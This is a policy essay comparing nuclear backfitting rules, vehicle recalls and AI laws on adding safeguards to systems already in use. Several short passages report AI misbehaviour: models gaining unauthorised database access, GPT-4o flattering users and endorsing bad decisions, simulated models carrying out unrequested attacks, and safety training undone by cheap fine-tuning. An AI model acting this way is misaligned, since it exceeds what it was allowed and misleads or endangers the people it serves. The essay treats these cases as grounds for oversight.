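Suppose an accident has a 1 in 50,000 chance each year and would expose nearby residents to a combined 500,000 person-rem of radiation. (One person-rem is one rem received by one person, and the average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources.) A safeguard that prevented the whole release would avert 10 person-rem a year on average.

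NRC (2022) values each person-rem at $5,200. It starts from $9 million, the value that agencies put on preventing one death, and multiplies this by the chance that one person-rem causes a fatal cancer, about 5.8 in 10,000. For a plant with 20 years left to run:

- Averted dose: 500,000 × 1/50,000 = 10 person-rem a year
- Value: 10 × $5,200 = $52,000 a year
- Value over 20 years: $52,000 × 20 = about $1 million

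A $16 million safeguard fails this test badly. It would pass only if the accident were more than 15 times as likely, or if the safeguard had other large benefits, such as keeping farmland usable. Discounting future benefits at 3% a year would reduce the $1 million to about $780,000.

The calculated benefit is proportional to the estimated probability, so a tenfold error in the probability changes the benefit tenfold. But under the adequate-protection track, the NRC can require a safeguard without showing that it passes this calculation.

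### The dispute over filtered vents

Regulators used a similar calculation to decide a real case after Fukushima. In a meltdown, steam and hydrogen build up inside the containment building, and operators may have to open a vent to keep it from bursting. Venting also releases radioactive material, most of which a filter could trap. The United States had 31 reactors with relatively small containments like those at Fukushima. In March 2012 the NRC ordered their owners to install reliable vents, and that November its staff recommended filters as well.

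The NRC's *Evaluation of Options* compared a filtered vent with a cheaper vent that would work during a meltdown but had no filter. The table gives the staff's estimates per reactor. The last row, which also doubles the value of averted radiation, comes from NRC slides:

| | Stronger vent without a filter | Vent with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2.0 million | $16.1 million |
| Benefit, if a meltdown happens once in 50,000 years | $0.8 million | $1.3 million |
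| Benefit, if once in 5,000 years | $7.8 million | $13.4 million |
| Benefit, if once in 5,000 years and averted radiation is worth twice as much | $9.4 million | $16.5 million |

The staff's best estimate was that a filter cost 12 times as much as it was worth. They recommended it anyway, arguing that the figures left out important advantages. For example, operators would be more willing to vent hydrogen early if the release were clean, and a filter would still help if other barriers failed in a way nobody had predicted.

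The estimate of damage was uncertain too. In one pessimistic simulation, an accident cost $33 billion. At that figure, the averted damage outside the plant would be worth $11.6 million per reactor, compared with $0.6 million in the main estimate. But some people told the staff that a filter might cost two or three times the estimate.

In *US orders its nuclear sites to upgrade vents*, Daly (2013) reports that US utilities called filters unnecessary and expensive, although Japan and much of Europe required them. The NRC's staff counted 44 boiling-water reactors outside the United States. Thirteen had working filters, and the owners of another 25 had committed to installing them.

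In March 2013 the commissioners ordered the stronger vents and postponed a decision on filters. One of them, Kristine Svinicki, had said a year earlier that a filter would be used only after a chain of failures too long ever to occur at an American reactor. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Filter or Not to Filter, That is the Question* replied that an unfiltered vent would be used only after an equally long chain, yet all five commissioners had voted to require vents.

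This reply is only partly right about the vents ordered in 2012, because operators were meant to use those before the fuel melted. It is much stronger against the 2013 decision, which required vents that would work after a meltdown. If a meltdown was too unlikely to justify a filter, it was also too unlikely to justify the stronger vent. Price better explains why the commissioners required the vent but not the filter. On the best estimate, the stronger vent's benefit was 38% of its cost and the filter's was 8%, but the commissioners were willing to accept the shortfall for a vent that cost $2 million.

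By 2015 the NRC staff no longer supported filters. Satorius (2015), in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*, reports that a fuller analysis had found that a meltdown was less likely and that pumping water onto the molten core would protect the containment in many accidents, even without a filter. The risk of fatal cancer was already less than a tenth of the NRC's safety goal, so the staff concluded that a filter could not bring a "substantial" improvement.

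That conclusion depended on what the NRC chose to count. Its numerical safety goals cover deaths, but the largest share of the filter's estimated benefit, about 45%, came from avoiding damage outside the plant. The analysis also left out sabotage and terrorism. In August 2015 the commissioners voted 3 to 1 not to seek public comment on requiring filters, according to Senator Markey's office (2015), which condemned the decision.

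The way the NRC classified each safeguard mattered as much as the numbers. It had treated the emergency pumps and the 2012 vents as necessary for adequate protection, so they did not have to pass a cost test. Its staff analysed filters as an additional improvement, which had to pass one. In December 2011 the commissioners had warned their staff not to invoke adequate protection without a fully developed justification. Requiring that justification prevents an agency from avoiding the cost test whenever it likes, but it also means a safeguard against a very unlikely accident will usually face the test.

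The work that the NRC did require took years. The last plants complied with the order for stronger vents in June 2019, more than eight years after Fukushima, according to the NRC history.

### Deadlines in Japan and reviews in Europe

In 2012 Japan's parliament changed the law so that new safety standards would apply to existing reactors. The next year a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, issued standards covering larger earthquakes and tsunamis, severe accidents and deliberate aircraft crashes. Owners had to meet the main requirements before restarting a reactor. They retired 11 reactors outside Fukushima, in many cases because the upgrades would have cost too much.

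Owners had more time to build a protected backup facility from which staff could cool the reactor after a terrorist attack. The regulator first set a common deadline of 2018, then gave each plant five years from the approval of its detailed construction plans. When several companies fell behind again, the regulator refused to extend the deadline further. Kyushu Electric Power therefore shut down Unit 1 of its Sendai plant on 16 March 2020, a day before the deadline, and restarted it that November after finishing the facility.

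The Sendai reactor was shut down in March 2020 because its backup facility was not finished by the deadline. Nobody had discovered a new danger, and the reactor had run without the facility since 2015. Extending the deadline again would have given other owners less reason to finish on time, though an economist might call the shutdown wasteful because the risk did not change when the deadline passed. The regulator could enforce the standard without proving that an attack was likely. Under the American cost test, doing so would have been very difficult.

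European regulators rely more on regular reviews. EU law requires the owner of a nuclear plant to reassess its safety at least every ten years in light of operating experience, research and new international standards, and then to make reasonably practicable improvements. In 2021 the French regulator set conditions for running 32 older reactors beyond 40 years. These included adding a way to spread and cool a molten core so that it would not melt through the concrete below. The original designers had not planned for such an accident.

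A European owner therefore has to look for outdated assumptions even if nothing has gone wrong, which addresses the Kemeny Commission's complaint. However, ten years between reviews is far too long for AI, and the phrase "reasonably practicable" allows disputes about cost. The owner may also take years to fix a problem that a review finds.

### What AI laws require of older systems

The EU AI Act treats high-risk systems and general-purpose models differently. Under Article 111, providers of most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties take effect must comply only if they later change the design significantly. The duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

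| System already on the market | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| High-risk system used by private companies | Comply only after a significant design change |
| High-risk system meant for public authorities | Comply by 2 August 2030 |
| General-purpose model released before 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |

The European Commission's Omnibus proposal also moved the cut-off for older systems to the new starting dates. This would give a provider of hiring software 16 more months to release a product that qualifies for the exemption. If two companies sold identical software, one from November 2027 and the other from January 2028, only the second would have to meet the high-risk requirements, although applicants would face the same danger from both.

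The exemption can also discourage improvements. If the first company finds a serious flaw that it can fix only by redesigning the software, the redesign may count as a significant change and trigger all the high-risk duties. The company might then leave the flaw unfixed. A regulator could avoid this by letting providers make safety fixes without losing the exemption, though providers would then be tempted to describe other changes as safety fixes.

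General-purpose models have no permanent exemption, but their providers get two years to comply, by which time many of the older models will be out of use. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model without waiting for the provider to release a new version.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and update them as appropriate. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Developers must also state in the framework what would prompt an update. New York and Illinois have similar annual review requirements.

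The state laws do not exempt older models from these frameworks, but they do not say what a developer must do about a released model when the framework changes. A developer could decide in its annual review that its test of whether a model helps with biological weapons was too easy, write a harder one, and apply it only to new models. SB 53 requires developers to publish risk assessments only for new models and substantially modified versions of old ones, so the developer would not have to publish one for an old model it left unchanged.

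AI risks can also change a lot within a year. Ziosi and colleagues write that in the year after California passed SB 53, hypothetical risks became documented concerns, as models found unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A developer that reviewed its framework just before such a discovery could go almost 12 months before its next required review.

### Recalls by software update

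American vehicle law requires manufacturers to fix safety defects in cars they have already sold, at their own expense, even if the cars met every federal standard at the time of sale. New standards, however, generally apply only to new cars. For example, regulators required electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, in all new passenger cars by the 2012 model year, but didn't require owners or manufacturers to add it to older ones.

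In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars in the United States, nearly all of those it had sold there. The recall concerned Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane while the driver is supposed to stay attentive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to the recall. It sent the cars a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks, so most owners did not need to visit a garage.

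NHTSA had opened its investigation in August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles, so the decision to recall the cars took more than two years. Fast updates help only if someone quickly decides they are necessary. NHTSA later reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part.

The update may also have been inadequate. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second investigation because cars with the new software had crashed too. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse part of it. A regulator that requires a software fix should therefore also require evidence that it works and make sure users can't turn it off without good reason.

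An AI law could adopt the duty to fix defects regardless of a product's age. It would have to define "defect" for a model that gives billions of different answers. A single harmful answer would probably not qualify, but a reproducible way to get instructions for a biological weapon would be a much clearer case.

### What a developer can still change

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its business partners control, so they can add a filter, restrict an account or withdraw the model for everyone at once. Anthropic stopped access to two models on 12 June 2026, according to The News International. It did so because of US export controls, not a discovery about safety. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

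The suspension shows that a company can take its most advanced products out of use almost immediately, but customers lost access for 19 days. A hospital or an electricity company that depends on a model would need a replacement ready, and a standard could require one. Withdrawing a product from customers also doesn't stop the developer from using copies of it for its own research.

Changing the model is less disruptive but can cause new harm. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and found that it now flattered users and endorsed bad decisions. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. OpenAI started to withdraw it after three days. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had shown in 2023 that further training, even on harmless material, can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

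Each update therefore requires new tests, including tests of safeguards that nobody meant to change. The NRC's rule covers a similar problem in its factor on added complexity. The amount of retesting depends on the fix. A developer that adds a filter outside the model can keep most of its evidence about what the model can do and test mainly the filter, but if it retrains the model, it has to treat the result largely as a new product.

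Safeguards are hardest to add to models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, have been released. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's help. Meta said in March 2025 that its Llama models had been downloaded a billion times. Even if 99.99% of those copies were deleted, 100,000 would remain, and an attacker would need only one.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people who want to misuse the model have no reason to install it. They can also remove safeguards themselves. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues used a single graphics processor and less than $200 to undo most of the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model. Platforms can stop offering the files and cloud companies can refuse to run them, which would prevent some less skilled users from using the model. Beyond that, authorities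 can only strengthen defences outside the model, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Some protection can survive release if developers build it in early. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had filtered texts about dangerous biology out of a model's training data. The resulting model resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such texts far better than models with safeguards added later. But it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The models were small, and an attacker with more computing power might train for longer.

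A standard that relies on adding safeguards to systems already in use is much weaker for released weights than for hosted models, because the developer can act only before releasing the weights. A regulator could reasonably require stronger evidence about unlikely catastrophes from a developer that plans to publish its weights, because the regulator will not be able to order an effective fix if that evidence turns out to be wrong.

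### The case for exempting older systems

Developers and their customers need to know which rules apply to them. A company that met every requirement when it released a product may have priced its contracts accordingly, and a hospital may have spent a year testing the product for its own use. If a regulator could demand changes at any time, both would hesitate to invest. The NRC addresses this problem through its procedures. *Backfitting Guidelines* (Allison, Conran and Trottier, 1990) explains that plant owners should expect backfits, but that the agency may impose them only after a formal and systematic review.

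Cost is a stronger argument against retrofitting reactors than against adding safeguards to hosted AI models. The staff estimated that filtered vents for the 31 American reactors would have cost about $500 million, because each reactor needed its own construction work. An AI developer can often write one filter and apply it to every user. The filter still has running costs, and it may block legitimate work such as vaccine research.

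Exempting every existing product also leaves in place any risks its designers failed to understand, for as long as people use it. The exemption may also lead owners to use it for longer. The economist Robert Stavins concluded in 2006 that American environmental rules with stricter limits for new plants had encouraged companies to keep old, dirtier plants running. In AI, an exemption would give companies a reason to release a model just before the deadline, perhaps without the tests that the new rule would require.

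Adding safeguards to an AI system already in use matters less if the system will soon be retired. A nuclear reactor may run for 60 years, while companies often replace a frontier model within a year or two. But an older model can remain inside other products for much longer, particularly in hospitals and factories that change equipment slowly, and people can keep using released weights indefinitely.

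The two American tracks could help an AI regulator, but only if it sets a minimum level of protection first. Suppose a new filter for a hosted model costs $5 million a year and would prevent an attack that kills 10,000 people. With the NRC's $9 million per death:

- If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year: one expected death, so the filter is worth $9 million and passes
- If it has a 1 in 100,000 chance: 0.1 expected deaths, so the filter is worth $0.9 million and fails

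Nobody can reliably tell these two probabilities apart for an AI-assisted attack, so the cost test can't establish whether a safeguard is justified. A regulator could instead include some safeguards in the minimum requirements, such as an effective filter on any model that gives expert help with pathogens, and apply the cost test only to improvements beyond that minimum, where a mistake would matter less. Companies would object that a regulator might keep adding to the minimum. The NRC's requirement for a documented justification is a sensible protection against this.

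### What should trigger a change?

Adding safeguards is easiest to justify after an incident, because the danger is no longer hypothetical. Tesla's recall and OpenAI's new limits on internet access during training both followed harm to outsiders. But responding to incidents can help prevent a first catastrophe only if near misses count as incidents, such as when an agent gets past one barrier and stops at the next.

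A test designed for new models can reveal the danger earlier by uncovering a weakness in a model that people already use. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, for example, both GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol carried out attacks that no one had requested. But if a bad result forces a developer to make an expensive change, the developer has a reason not to test its older models. The law would have to require those tests or let a public body run them.

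A single test result can also be wrong. Researchers might bypass a safeguard using a method that works only under unusual conditions, or a grading program might flag harmless answers. A regulator could give the developer a few days to reproduce the result, and require temporary restrictions in the meantime if the possible harm is severe. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms works similarly.

A fixed review date works even when nobody reports a problem. If dangers are discovered at random times and reviews are annual, a developer that waits for the next review will leave each danger in place for six months on average. Quarterly reviews would cut this to six weeks, but they would take four times as much staff time and might become a formality. The interval could depend on how many people use the model and how much harm it could do.

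The three triggers work best together. The regulator can set a review date by which developers must run the latest tests on every model still in use, and can then require a fix if a model does badly, without waiting for an accident. After an incident, the regulator should be able to act at once, before a full analysis of costs. If a model's weights are to be released, a review is useful only before the release.
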